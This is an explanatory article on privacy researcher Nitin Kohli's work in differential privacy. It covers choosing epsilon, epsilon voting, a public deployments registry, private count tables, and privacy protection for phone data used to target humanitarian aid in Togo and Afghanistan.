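# Nitin Kohli: career and work on privacy, fairness and the governance of algorithms

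## Kohli's career and the idea of differential privacy

Nitin Kohli is a privacy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He heads the Data Privacy Lab at the Center for Effective Global Action (CEGA), a Berkeley research center that studies which policies and programs help people in poverty. Most of his papers concern differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probabilities of a computation's outputs only slightly. Census bureaus, health departments and aid organizations hold data that outside researchers would like to use but that could harm the people in the records if exposed. Differential privacy is a common standard for releasing statistics from such data.

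Besides the mathematics, Kohli has written papers on who should choose the strength of the privacy guarantee, what villagers in Togo think about the use of their phone records, and how professionals can challenge an automated decision.

### Training at Berkeley

Kohli took all his degrees at Berkeley. He has a bachelor's in mathematics and statistics, with departmental honors in statistics, and then a master's in information and data science and a PhD, both from the School of Information. His publications from his doctoral years already mix technical work with law and social science. The bibliography page *Nitin Kohli*, an aggregator's list useful mainly for dates, has 14 entries for 2018 to 2025. The two earliest, both from 2018, are on a voting procedure for setting a privacy parameter and on bias in automated decision-making.

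Paul Laskowski, of the School of Information, worked with Kohli on the voting procedure and has continued to co-author statistical work with him, most recently in 2026. Deirdre Mulligan, a legal scholar at the same school, wrote with him in 2019 and 2020 about disclosing privacy parameters, the meanings of fairness in different disciplines, and letting professionals question the algorithms they use. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, co-wrote the fairness paper and joined Kohli and Laskowski in 2019 on a research agenda for privacy in polystores, systems that combine different kinds of databases.

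Kohli completed his dissertation, *Leveraging Differential Privacy While Attending to Social and Political Commitments*, in 2021. Readers need to know what differential privacy guarantees to understand the dissertation's question.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose an agency publishes the number of poor households in a village, then publishes it again after one new family moves in. A neighbor can subtract one figure from the other to learn whether the new family is poor. Leaving out names and reporting only totals do not prevent this, because an exact total depends on each person in it.

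In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a property that rules out this kind of subtraction. They first called it ε-indistinguishability, and it became ε-differential privacy within the year. It applies to a mechanism, meaning a randomized procedure that turns data into a released statistic or decision. The randomness is essential because a procedure that always returns the exact total cannot have the property.

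Kohli and Tschantz (2023), in *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy*, state the definition for a survey. Write the dataset as a list x with one entry per person. A second list x′ is a neighbor of x if it differs in exactly one person's entry. A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

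P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

Here P means probability and e is a constant, about 2.718. Because x and x′ are interchangeable, the inequality holds in both directions, so changing one person's entry can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A person can leave their entry blank to refuse to take part, so the bound also covers the choice of whether to participate. The bound holds whatever everyone else has reported, even if an attacker already knows every other entry in the dataset.

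Epsilon, the privacy parameter, sets how strong the guarantee is. At epsilon 0 the two probabilities must be equal, which gives perfect privacy but a useless statistic, because the output cannot depend on anybody's data. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at epsilon 0.1, 2.72 at epsilon 1, and 148 at epsilon 5.

These factors limit what an attacker can learn. If an attacker knows every other entry and thinks the new family is equally likely to be poor or not, then by Bayes' rule the released statistic can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. The attacker's confidence can rise from 50 percent to at most 52.5 percent at epsilon 0.1, 73 percent at epsilon 1, and just over 99 percent at epsilon 5. The formal guarantee still holds at epsilon 5 but protects very little against this attacker.

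### A count with Laplace noise

The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise to a count. Changing one person's answer can move a count by 1 at most, so the noise has to blur a difference of 1. The Laplace distribution does this with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially on both sides. With scale 1/ε, its density at a noise value z is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|).

If two neighboring datasets have true counts of 20 and 21, the distances from any released number to 20 and to 21 differ by at most 1. The two densities at that number therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

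The same formula also determines how much accuracy is lost. The average absolute size of Laplace noise equals its scale, so the released count is off by 1/ε on average, or by 1 when ε is 1 and by 10 when ε is 0.1. The chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−εt), which gives the last column below.

| Epsilon | Largest change in any output's probability | Highest confidence an attacker can reach from 50% | Expected absolute error of a count | Error stays within this range 95% of the time |
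|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | factor of 1.11 | 52.5% | 10 | ±30 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.65 | 62.2% | 2 | ±6 |
| 1 | factor of 2.72 | 73.1% | 1 | ±3 |
| 5 | factor of 148 | 99.3% | 0.2 | ±0.6 |

The error does not depend on the size of the count, so it matters more for small counts. *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms*, which Kohli wrote with Laskowski (2026), uses a table of US bird flu cases by state as of February 27, 2025, in which California had 38, Colorado 10 and Wisconsin 1. If noise at epsilon 0.1 were added to one of these counts at a time, the expected error would be 10. California's count would still be recognizable as a few dozen, but Colorado's expected error would be as large as its count, and Wisconsin's count would come out below zero about 45 percent of the time. For a disease with 100,000 cases nationally, the same error would be negligible.

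Two properties make the definition practical. First, an analyst can round the noisy count, replace negative values with zero or feed the result into another model without weakening the guarantee, as long as the analyst does not go back to the original data. These adjustments can still distort the statistics. Second, privacy losses add up. An agency that answers one question at epsilon 0.4 and another at epsilon 0.6 has given an overall guarantee at epsilon 1. Researchers call this total the privacy budget. Without such accounting, an attacker could ask for the same noisy count a thousand times and average out the noise.

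Many systems use a looser version with a second parameter, delta, which adds a small allowance to the right-hand side:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Delta has to be very small for the looser definition to offer much protection. A procedure that publishes the whole dataset with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies that definition even when epsilon is zero. The risk of publishing everything is remote if delta is one in a billion, but unacceptable if it is one in a hundred.

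### The question of the dissertation

Kohli's dissertation was about how to use differential privacy while serving other social and political commitments. The question arises because the inequality above contains no rule for choosing epsilon. Each row of the table trades something respondents want against something readers of the statistics want, and an agency usually has duties to both groups. Kohli and Laskowski's voting procedure gives the choice of epsilon to the people whose data are at stake. With Dwork and Mulligan, Kohli later argued that organizations should at least disclose the epsilon values they use.

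The same error also matters more in a small population than in a large one. Suppose a government distributes money by population and protects each local count at epsilon 0.1. An error of 10 people is a quarter of the population in a settlement of 40, but only 0.025% in a district of 40,000. Residents of both places get equal privacy, but the small settlement bears much more of the risk of receiving the wrong amount.

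The error's importance also depends on the decision. If a ministry builds a clinic wherever at least 500 children live, noise of 10 could leave a village with 505 children without a clinic but would almost never matter to a village with 900. Kohli and Tschantz point to this when they distinguish the familiar trade-off between privacy and the accuracy of a statistic from a trade-off between privacy and the accuracy of the intervention that relies on it. For an aid program, the accuracy of the intervention seems the better measure, since the aid is what people receive.

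Readers can also misuse the output. Kohli and Tschantz imagine the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated suspected communists in the United States, surveying a guild of screenwriters for political dissidents. A trusted intermediary adds the noise correctly, but the committee does not understand noise and plans to make trouble for its chief suspect if the published count is not zero. Differential privacy limits how much the suspect's own answer can change the chance of this, but it does not make the chance small, and the suspect may suffer for a count that is nonzero only because of the noise.

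Kohli has worked both on theorems and on questions that a theorist could reasonably leave to lawyers and policymakers. He uses game theory, cryptography and statistics to build mechanisms with provable guarantees and to show where a technology falls short in a particular setting. He cited the dissertation again in papers from 2023 and 2024, by which time he was drawing more of his examples from poor countries.

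### From the School of Information to CEGA

After his PhD, Kohli became a postdoctoral scholar at CEGA. In August 2023, CEGA's working paper series carried *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (Blumenstock and Kohli, 2023), a research agenda for privacy in digital finance in emerging markets. His paper with the computer scientist Michael Carl Tschantz appeared that October, but Kohli had done most of his work on it while still at the School of Information. By August 2024 he was listing CEGA as his affiliation, in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (Kohli and Blumenstock, 2024), a study of phone data in aid and lending decisions.

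Joshua Blumenstock, Kohli's main collaborator since 2023, has a post at the School of Information and is faculty co-director of CEGA. He uses large digital datasets, such as mobile phone metadata (records of calls, messages and locations, without the content of the communications), to study and fight poverty. This work gave Kohli's methods a specific and difficult use, because governments were starting to use data that people had produced without meaning to when deciding who gets benefits. Zoe Kahn, also of the School of Information, brought in the views of the people the data described. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024), with Kohli and Blumenstock among its co-authors, examined privacy in rural Togo. In the same year, Kahn and Kohli wrote about whose expertise should count in judging the social effects of generative AI.

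By the autumn of 2025 Kohli was running his own group. On October 27 of that year CEGA (2025) advertised for an engineer to join its "new Data Privacy Lab" and named him as the lab's Principal Investigator. The lab's subject is wider than differential privacy. CEGA's *Privacy Engineer, Data Privacy Lab* lists several other privacy-enhancing technologies:

- synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones
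- homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting them
- secure multi-party computation, in which several organizations compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs
- private set intersection, with which two organizations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest

The encryption methods hide the inputs while a computation runs, whereas differential privacy limits what the result reveals about any one person. If two ministries use encryption to compute an exact count of poor households, neither sees the other's files, but the count can still expose a family that just moved in. A data-sharing project may well need both protections.

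The lab plans to build such systems with partner organizations in low- and middle-income countries, record where the work runs into trouble, and turn the experience into a "privacy playbook" for others. In *Postdoctoral Scholar, Data Privacy Lab*, CEGA advertised a post starting between November 2025 and January 2026 for a researcher trained in qualitative or design methods, who would use interviews, focus groups and participatory design to fit the technology to its users. Hiring for those skills is consistent with the dissertation's concerns. The playbook's usefulness will depend on whether lessons from a handful of partners carry over to other countries and agencies.

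Kohli's two papers from April 2026 list CEGA as his affiliation but don't give a job title. One is the work with Laskowski on tables of counts. The other, *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026), analyzes how to distribute scarce aid under differential privacy. Ben Jacobsen is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to the paper, a Gates Foundation grant supported Kohli.

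The Gates Foundation has made at least two awards to Berkeley in this area. In November 2021 it committed $2.3 million over 37 months, partly to explore the value and limits of privacy techniques for financial data, according to the foundation's *University of California, Berkeley* (2021). In September 2025 it awarded $1,702,107 over 23 months to demonstrate and codify good practice in using privacy-enhancing technologies to exchange sensitive data for economic development in Africa and Asia, according to its *University of California, Berkeley* (2025). The second grant probably pays for the Data Privacy Lab, since its purpose is very close to the lab's plan and it came a month before CEGA's hiring notice. This is not certain, however, because the foundation's records name neither Kohli nor CEGA.

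## Choosing epsilon and keeping private statistics accurate

### Why the definition leaves epsilon open

The definition of differential privacy includes no rule for choosing epsilon. Eight years after it appeared, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues wrote in *Differential Privacy* (2014) that there was still no rigorous method for doing so.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, give two reasons why epsilon is hard to choose. First, for many analyses, nobody knows the most accurate answer obtainable at a given epsilon, though technical research can close that gap over time. Second, people must judge how much privacy a finding is worth, which technical research can't settle. They may accept weaker protection for research on a cure for cancer than for a study of shopping habits, or when contracts and laws also restrict the analysts.

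Epsilon also means little unless one knows what it protects. Suppose a movie service offers epsilon 0.1 for each film a customer watches, which hides whether the customer watched one particular film. But for a customer who has watched 100 films, the guarantee for the whole history is only epsilon 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. A rival that offers epsilon 1 for the whole history protects this customer far better, even though its stated epsilon is ten times larger.

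Large epsilons are hard to compare even when the unit is the same. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan describe, for example, a database on flossing. Publishing everyone's name and flossing habits has infinite epsilon, and so does publishing only the exact number of people who floss, though the list of names exposes far more. Small epsilons don't have this problem, because an observer can barely tell whether a given person is in the data.

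### Voting on epsilon

Kohli's earliest proposal for choosing epsilon, made with Laskowski in *Epsilon Voting* (Kohli and Laskowski, 2018), was to have the people in the data vote on it. Each user of a system reports the epsilon they want, and a "chooser mechanism" turns the reports into a single value for everyone. Kohli and Laskowski studied whether a chooser could respond to the votes, treat voters anonymously, protect the privacy of the votes and give voters no reason to lie.

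*Choosing Epsilon for Privacy as a Service*, a 2019 paper on markets for privacy, argues that people will exaggerate their need for privacy, and analysts will exaggerate their need for accuracy, if they lose nothing by doing so.

Suppose five users want epsilons of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3. If the chooser takes the average, the result is 0.96, but the user who wants 3 can raise it to exactly 3 by reporting 13.2. If the chooser takes the median, the result is 0.5. No report from that user can raise it, and a report below 0.5 would lower it, so the user gains nothing by misreporting.

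This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each user has one favorite value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Under that assumption, Kohli and Laskowski found that a broad class of choosers is possible, which generalizes the median and similar rules. Without it, the only feasible choosers are "randomized dictatorships with phantoms", which are truthful but let at most one user affect the result. In voting theory, a phantom is a ballot that the designer fills in beforehand.

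The usefulness of epsilon voting therefore depends heavily on whether people's preferences have a single peak, and in some plausible cases they don't. Suppose a health statistic is useless below epsilon 1. A patient might like epsilon 2 best, epsilon 0 second best and epsilon 0.5 least, because 0.5 gives up some privacy without making the statistic useful.

Voting on epsilon doesn't fully remove the need for someone to choose a privacy level. An exact median can reveal how somebody voted, so a private voting method has to add randomness, and someone must decide how much. Voters also need to understand what they are voting on. The median gives every vote equal weight, so a person who could go to prison if exposed has no more influence than one who would be mildly embarrassed.

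### What organizations actually choose

In most organizations, engineers and researchers choose epsilon. Between July and October 2016, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed 11 people at seven organizations, all the ones they knew to be using differential privacy. Three of the organizations were technology companies, and the rest worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

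One interviewee reported a total epsilon budget of 0.1 and called it "an arbitrary choice." Another organization was considering 1, 2 and 4 over a year. An epsilon of 4 can raise an attacker's confidence from 50 to 98 percent, while 0.1 barely raises it. Comparing these values may still mislead, because some organizations protected a person's whole record and others protected only single events, such as a visit to one website.

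The teams' methods for choosing epsilon varied as much as the values they chose. Some ran simulations until the results were accurate enough for their product. Others started from an earlier system and looked for an epsilon that gave the same accuracy. One team worked out how an attacker might identify people, set epsilon to prevent that, and only then checked accuracy. The results were more accurate than it needed, so it could collect less data. This was the only approach that put privacy first, and Dwork and colleagues concluded that almost all the others favored usefulness over privacy.

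Interviewees also had trouble explaining budgets to their colleagues, especially the rule that analysts must stop asking questions once a budget runs out. Theorems persuaded few people, but simulations with sliders did better. The sample is small, and the interviews are now a decade old. In 2019 the three authors said that more recent conversations suggested practitioners were still struggling with the same questions.

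### The epsilon registry

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" so that organizations could learn from one another and outsiders could compare them. For each dataset, an organization would disclose:

- the ways in which information about one person could reach another
- the unit of protection, such as one event or a person's whole history
- the epsilon for each unit
- the "burn rate", or how fast privacy losses build up over time
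- the total loss at which it stops using the data
- the version of differential privacy
- its reasons for all these choices

The burn rate matters because even a modest epsilon can accumulate quickly. Weekly releases at epsilon 0.1 add up to 5.2 in a year if they all use the same data. The reasons for choosing an epsilon matter because the number alone doesn't show whether anybody thought about it. *We Need a Standard*, a 2025 study of a possible privacy label, let experts name the important details and analyzed about twice as many details as the 2016 interviews had.

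The authors doubted that companies would disclose any of this voluntarily. Companies rarely describe their data protection in detail, and a precise public statement creates legal risk if their practice later departs from it. The authors therefore called for a law requiring disclosure.

A registry now exists, though the law does not. For years the nearest substitutes were informal collections such as Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The Irish company Oblivious built a first prototype in 2024. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes the live registry that a team including researchers from Harvard and the open-source project OpenDP announced in September 2025. Their research prototype covered 21 real deployments.

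They tested the prototype with 16 practitioners, who had a higher opinion of deployments that disclosed more. That gives organizations some reason to be open. But participants also worried that an entry could attract regulators' attention, and that popular but poor choices could become standard.

Kohli and 14 co-authors wrote a draft plan for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to host the registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to realize the 2019 proposal, but makes participation voluntary. In February 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date for NIST's version. The group was still revising the draft in March after public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. It is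 unclear whether NIST met the August date.

Under Howarth's plan, an editorial board would check that entries are complete but would not judge how good the protection is. The registry can still help a conscientious engineer find a sensible starting point, but it does much less to pressure a firm with an embarrassing epsilon, because the firm can choose not to take part.

### How participants would compare the guarantees

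An organization must also choose a version of differential privacy. Kohli and Tschantz compare three versions from the viewpoint of someone deciding whether to join a study. The pure version has only epsilon, the approximate version adds a small allowance called delta, and the third sets epsilon to zero and keeps only delta. They give each consequence a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the participant, and average these numbers, weighted by probability, to get an expected utility.

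Earlier work had shown that pure differential privacy limits the change in a participant's expected utility to a factor of e^ε. This holds only if no utility is negative, which is an arbitrary restriction. Suppose joining a study cuts a person's chance of escaping trouble from 2/7 to 1/7, the largest drop that an epsilon of 0.69 allows. If escape has utility 2 and trouble has utility 0, expected utility halves, from 4/7 to 2/7. Subtracting 1 from both utilities doesn't change the person's preferences, but expected utility now falls from −3/7 to −5/7. Because the ratio changes while the loss is 2/7 on both scales, Kohli and Tschantz compare differences in expected utility instead of ratios.

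On this measure, approximate differential privacy can be more attractive than the pure version. Suppose a person values the gap between the best and worst outcomes at $100. Joining under the pure version at epsilon 1 could cost them up to about $46 in expectation, compared with about $5 under the approximate version at epsilon 0.1 and a delta of one in a million. Kohli and Tschantz show that a surveyor may have to pay people more to join under the pure version than under an approximate version with different parameters.

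The answer can change for people who consider some outcome infinitely bad, so that no payment could make up for any added chance of it. Under the pure version, an outcome that is impossible if they stay out remains impossible if they join, because multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. Delta can raise that probability from zero to one in a million, so these people might join only under the pure version. If the outcome is already possible when they stay out, even the pure version may let its probability rise, and then no payment is enough.

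So no version is best for everybody, and the sizes of epsilon and delta can matter more than which version is used. The model assumes that participants care only about consequences, so it doesn't account for someone who dislikes being studied even when nothing bad follows.

### Analyses that arrive as a black box

Once an organization has chosen a guarantee, it still has to get useful answers from the data. Adding noise to a count is easy because one person can change it by at most 1. A data holder often has no such limit for a researcher's own program. One unusual record might barely affect the result, or the program might print that record in full.

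In *Differential Privacy for Black-Box Statistical Analyses* (2023), Kohli and Laskowski present a method that wraps an arbitrary, untrusted program so that the released output satisfies differential privacy. An analyst can then submit a program without first proving how much one person's data could affect its output.

### Tables of counts

In their 2026 paper, Kohli and Laskowski take the total epsilon as given and study how best to use it. Some readers of a table want the count for one place, such as the number of bird flu cases in Colorado, while others want to know about the whole column, such as the share of states with no cases. They point out that standard methods of adding noise aim to keep each count close to the truth, which can distort the column as a whole. If an agency adds whole-number noise at epsilon 0.1 and replaces negative results with zero, a true count of 5 becomes 0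 about 32 percent of the time, so a table of small counts can end up with far too many zeros.

Kohli and Laskowski build the table using a private estimate of the distribution of counts, meaning the share of categories that have each count. If the agency published that estimate separately, it would contradict the table.

The agency splits its privacy budget, the total epsilon, between the distribution (ε₁) and the individual counts (ε₂). The authors acknowledge that this split is a value judgment. Their rule of thumb, fitted to simulations on six synthetic datasets, gives the distribution about 51 percent of the budget when the total epsilon is 0.1 and 14 percent when it is 1.

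**Estimating the distribution.** One more bird flu patient in a state with no cases moves that state from the "0" group to the "1" group and leaves every other group alone. The cyclic Laplace mechanism adds noise with the same pattern. If ζᵢ is the true share of categories with count i, and there are n possible counts, the mechanism releases

Vᵢ = ζᵢ + Lᵢ − Lᵢ₊₁.

Each L is an independent Laplace draw with scale 1/(Nε₁), where N is the number of categories, except that Lₙ is the same draw as L₀, so the first and last categories share a draw. Each draw adds to one category exactly what it takes from a neighboring one, so the shares still sum to 1.

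Ordinary Laplace noise needs twice the scale, because one person changes two groups, and its errors accumulate when a reader adds groups together. For the share of categories with a count of 49 or less, its variance is 100 times that of the cyclic version. Both methods can produce negative shares, which the agency must correct, and the exact advantage may not hold after the correction. In experiments on school data at epsilon 1, the cyclic mechanism still outperformed ordinary Laplace noise and two more elaborate methods for every number of possible counts tested.

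The agency next needs a rule that gives, for each true count, the probability of publishing each possible count. Kohli and Laskowski require the estimated distribution to be a fixed point of this rule, so if the true counts follow that distribution, the published counts will too, on average.

Keeping the published distribution accurate can make more individual entries wrong. In a simplified example, 120 of 150 villages have no cases of a disease and 30 have one case each, and the agency already knows this distribution. At an epsilon of 0.69, the rule with the fewest wrong entries publishes zero for every village. Only 30 entries are wrong, but the table shows no cases at all. The best fixed-point rule changes a zero to a one with probability 1/6 and a one to a zero with probability 2/3. On average, 20 villages change in each direction, so the table still shows 30 villages with a case. But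 40 entries are wrong, and only 10 of the 30 villages shown with a case have one. The table is therefore useful for estimating how widespread the disease is, but unreliable for deciding where to send a nurse.

**Finding the rule quickly.** Standard optimization software can find the fixed-point rule with the smallest error in the counts, but it becomes too slow as the range of possible counts grows. Kohli and Laskowski prove that every private rule can be built from pieces called ε-scales, which are lists of probabilities where each entry equals the next one multiplied or divided by e^ε. Their faster algorithm adds these pieces until the rule is complete. It handled 2,000 possible counts in under ten seconds on a laptop. It doesn't guarantee the smallest error, but an agency can try several variants and keep the best without any further loss of privacy, because the algorithm uses only the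 private estimate of the distribution.

The experiments used 10,000 synthetic counts, the number of homicides in each of 3,136 US counties, and the number of teachers in each of 95,969 US schools. In the table below, distribution error is the average distance the published counts would have to move for their distribution to match the true one. Count error is the average distance between a published count and the true count.

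| Data | Total epsilon | Error measured | Best standard method | Fixed-point method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 0.1 | Distribution | 2.60 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic | 0.48 | Distribution | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Homicides | 0.1 | Distribution | 1.44 | 2.17 |
| Homicides | 0.48 | Count | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Homicides | 1 | Count | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The gains in the distribution are often very large. The exception is the homicide data at epsilon 0.1, perhaps because they have the fewest categories and therefore the most noise in the estimated distribution.

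The paper describes the loss of accuracy in the counts as often a few percentage points. That fits the homicide data at epsilon 0.48, where the rounded figures imply an increase in error of about 4 percent (the paper gives 5.7). But at epsilon 1 the increase is 16 percent, and the faster algorithm raises it to 20 percent, with an error of 0.66. Standard methods also always ran fastest. An agency would do well to use the fixed-point method when its readers mainly ask about the whole column, and ordinary noise when they look up particular places.

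### What a privacy budget leaves out

A broader criticism of privacy budgets is that they reduce the social context of the data to one number, which the organization that collected the data usually picks.

Kohli partly concedes the point about context in his papers. The comparison of utility functions shows that the same epsilon can be acceptable to one participant and intolerable to another. Registry entries are meant to include reasons and circumstances as well as numbers, and *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) likewise calls for organizations to publish the justifications for their choices. But the registry only informs readers about the context, and the system still applies one epsilon to people who face very different dangers.

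The interviews support the complaint about power, since nearly every organization put usefulness first. Voting would let the people in the data make one decision, but the organization would still decide what to collect, what the data are for and whether to hold a vote. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan acknowledge that differential privacy doesn't address a health database being built without consent or limit how an organization uses what it learns about a population. A disclosure law would do more to shift power than any of the mechanisms, because outsiders could challenge a weak privacy guarantee.

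Giving up epsilon doesn't avoid these choices, as a recent American decision shows. On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, banned added noise in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, has the stated aim of accurate and objective information. It tells the agencies to round or group their figures instead, and to withhold them only as a last resort. Neither agency could now publish a table made with Kohli and Laskowski's method.

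Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that the ban will make statistics less useful, less private or both. In one of her examples, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes only totals that combine firms, but these can still reveal how many people a single firm employs. Suppose the two breweries together employ 32 people, the two South Bend firms employ 28, and the county's two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 20. Adding 32 and 20 and subtracting 28 gives 24, which is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, so anyone with the published totals can work out that it employs 12 people.

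## Protecting people whose data guide humanitarian aid

### Finding poor people through their phones

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, a program to send emergency cash to people who had lost their income in the Covid-19 lockdowns. The government had no register of who was poor, and its latest census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. People joined Novissi by dialing in from a mobile phone. Those who qualified received about $10 every two weeks through mobile money, a service for holding and sending money on a basic phone.

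The first payments went to informal workers around the capital, Lomé. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes and evaluates the method the government adopted to reach poorer people in the countryside. The method used satellite images to estimate the average wealth of each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit. Within the poorest cantons, a machine-learning model estimated each subscriber's poverty from mobile phone metadata. The researchers had trained the model on data from subscribers who also answered a survey about their living standards.

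The program could afford to pay 29 percent of people in the chosen cantons. The phone method missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent, while the other methods available to the government missed 59 to 78 percent. A complete and current register of households would probably have missed fewer of them, but building one during the pandemic was not feasible.

The same records can hurt the people who produce them. They show roughly where a person sleeps, works and worships, which can reveal their religion, politics or sexual orientation. Removing names doesn't solve this, because few people share the same daily movements. Narayan, Kohli and Martin (2025), in *Addressing contemporary threats in anonymised healthcare data using privacy engineering*, warn of a similar danger in medicine, where AI and online sources can reveal sensitive traits without any identifying details.

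### Counting trips

Some aid decisions require only totals. After an earthquake, an agency may want to know how many people left each district and where they went. Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2024), in *Privacy guarantees for personal mobility data in humanitarian response*, protect a mobility matrix, a table that gives the number of trips from each region to every other region in a day. They count a trip when a subscriber calls or texts from one region and later does so from another. Their algorithm has three steps:

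1. To protect a whole person, the agency keeps at most T of that person's trips, chosen at random. To protect only single trips, it skips this step and sets T to 1.
2. It adds Laplace noise with scale T/ε to every count.
3. It suppresses noisy counts below a threshold, which was 15 in the tests.

The paper proves that the threshold is unlikely to remove large counts or keep small ones. It also gives a formula for choosing epsilon. For example, an agency that protects single trips and wants 95 percent confidence that a count is within 10 of the true value needs an epsilon of at least −ln(0.05)/10.5, or about 0.285.

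Protecting single trips gives frequent travelers much less privacy, because each trip adds to their total privacy loss. In Afghan phone records covering 305 days of 2020, the average subscriber made 14 trips between provinces, which gives a total loss of 7 at an epsilon of 0.5 per trip. At that loss, the definition of differential privacy allows probabilities to change by a factor of e^7, or about 1,100, though Kohli and colleagues say an observer can learn at most 7 times as much as if the person's data had been left out. One subscriber in 20 made 52 or more trips, and the guarantee gives them almost no protection. The guarantee is much stronger when the data cover only a short emergency. In the week after the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda, the average subscriber's loss from trips between districts was 0.77, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.

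The first test simulated epidemics in Afghanistan, using the records of 7.1 million subscribers. A standard disease model took the daily matrices as input. In the simulation, officials imposed restrictions wherever the model estimated that 20 percent of people were infected. The table compares decisions based on private matrices at epsilon 0.5 with those based on the originals. Recall is the share of restrictions triggered by the original data that the private data also triggered.

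| Where the outbreak starts | Accuracy, provinces | Recall, provinces | Accuracy, districts | Recall, districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 99% | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| Hirat | 96% | 85% | 72% | 35% |
| Random region | 97% | 89% | 79% | 53% |

The paper concludes that policymakers can switch to private matrices with relatively little loss of accuracy. That conclusion is fair for provinces but too optimistic for districts. Accuracy counts every day on which neither dataset would have triggered a restriction as correct, so it can be high even when the private data miss most of the restrictions. Results are worse for Hirat than for Kabul because far fewer trips start in Hirat (3,733 a day against 18,602), so noise and suppression change its counts proportionally more.

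The second test covered movement after the Lake Kivu earthquake and after the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan, which displaced more than 100,000 people. At epsilon 0.5, the private matrices understated total movement by 2.5 to 8.3 percent. More noise usually made these totals more accurate, because suppression removes small counts and heavy noise raises some of them enough to be kept. The noise at epsilon 0.1 raises a count of 10 to at least 15 about 30 percent of the time, compared with only 0.3 percent for the lighter noise at epsilon 1. Protecting all of a person's trips together, instead of each trip separately, raised the error for Kunduz provinces from about 2 percent to between 15 and 18 percent, though it slightly reduced the error for Rwandan districts.

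The private matrices also identified the three main destinations with 86 to 100 percent accuracy. These scores match 18 to 21 correct answers out of 21 (three destinations on each of seven days), so one answer changes the score by almost five percentage points. The paper's example of an agency that picks epsilon 0.5 over 0.1 to reach 90 percent accuracy therefore seems to depend on a single destination on a single day.

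Kohli and colleagues also attacked their own matrices with a program that predicts whether a given person's records went into them. On the original matrices it scored 0.62 to 0.63, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The noise lowered the score by at most 3 percent and sometimes not at all. The original matrices leaked little to this attack, and the noise removed only a small part of that leakage.

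### Choosing individuals

Novissi required a decision about each subscriber, and ordinary differential privacy makes such decisions very difficult. If the phone company gave the government a differentially private copy of its customer records, replacing a poor farmer's record with a rich trader's would barely change what the government saw, so the government could hardly tell which of them to pay.

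Kohli and Blumenstock address this with targeted differential privacy, which hides small differences between people and leaves large ones visible. They treat each record as a list of numbers and scale the records so that no two are more than a distance of 2 apart. The inequality that defines differential privacy then has to hold only when one person's record changes by at most B. Setting B to 2 gives ordinary differential privacy, and lowering it weakens the protection.

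They also prove a limit on B. Suppose the program requires a 99 percent chance that the private data leave a person's eligibility unchanged. It must select an eligible person with a probability of at least 0.99 and an ineligible one with a probability of at most 0.01, a ratio of at least 99. At epsilon 1, one step of size B can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.72, so it takes five steps to reach 99. Those five steps must fit into a distance of 2, so B can be at most 0.4. At epsilon 4, two steps are enough and B can be as high as 1. A value of B within the limit doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a real program may need a smaller one.

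Their algorithm first multiplies the records by a random table of −1s, 0s and 1s, which spreads each record over many more columns. It then adds noise, and the more columns there are, the less noise the guarantee requires. Finally, it uses a noisy summary of how the original columns vary together to return the records to their original number of columns. Similar people's records tend to remain similar, so a machine-learning model can still find patterns.

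The Togo experiments used ten measures of phone use, such as the number of calls at night, for about 4,200 people whose consumption was known from a survey. Kohli and Blumenstock scaled the results up to 4.95 million adults. Ordinary differential privacy wrongly excluded 115,000 more poor people than the original data did, while the targeted version with B at 0.25 excluded only 2,000 more. That increase is very small, because the phone method already misses around half of the poorest 29 percent, a group of about 1.4 million people.

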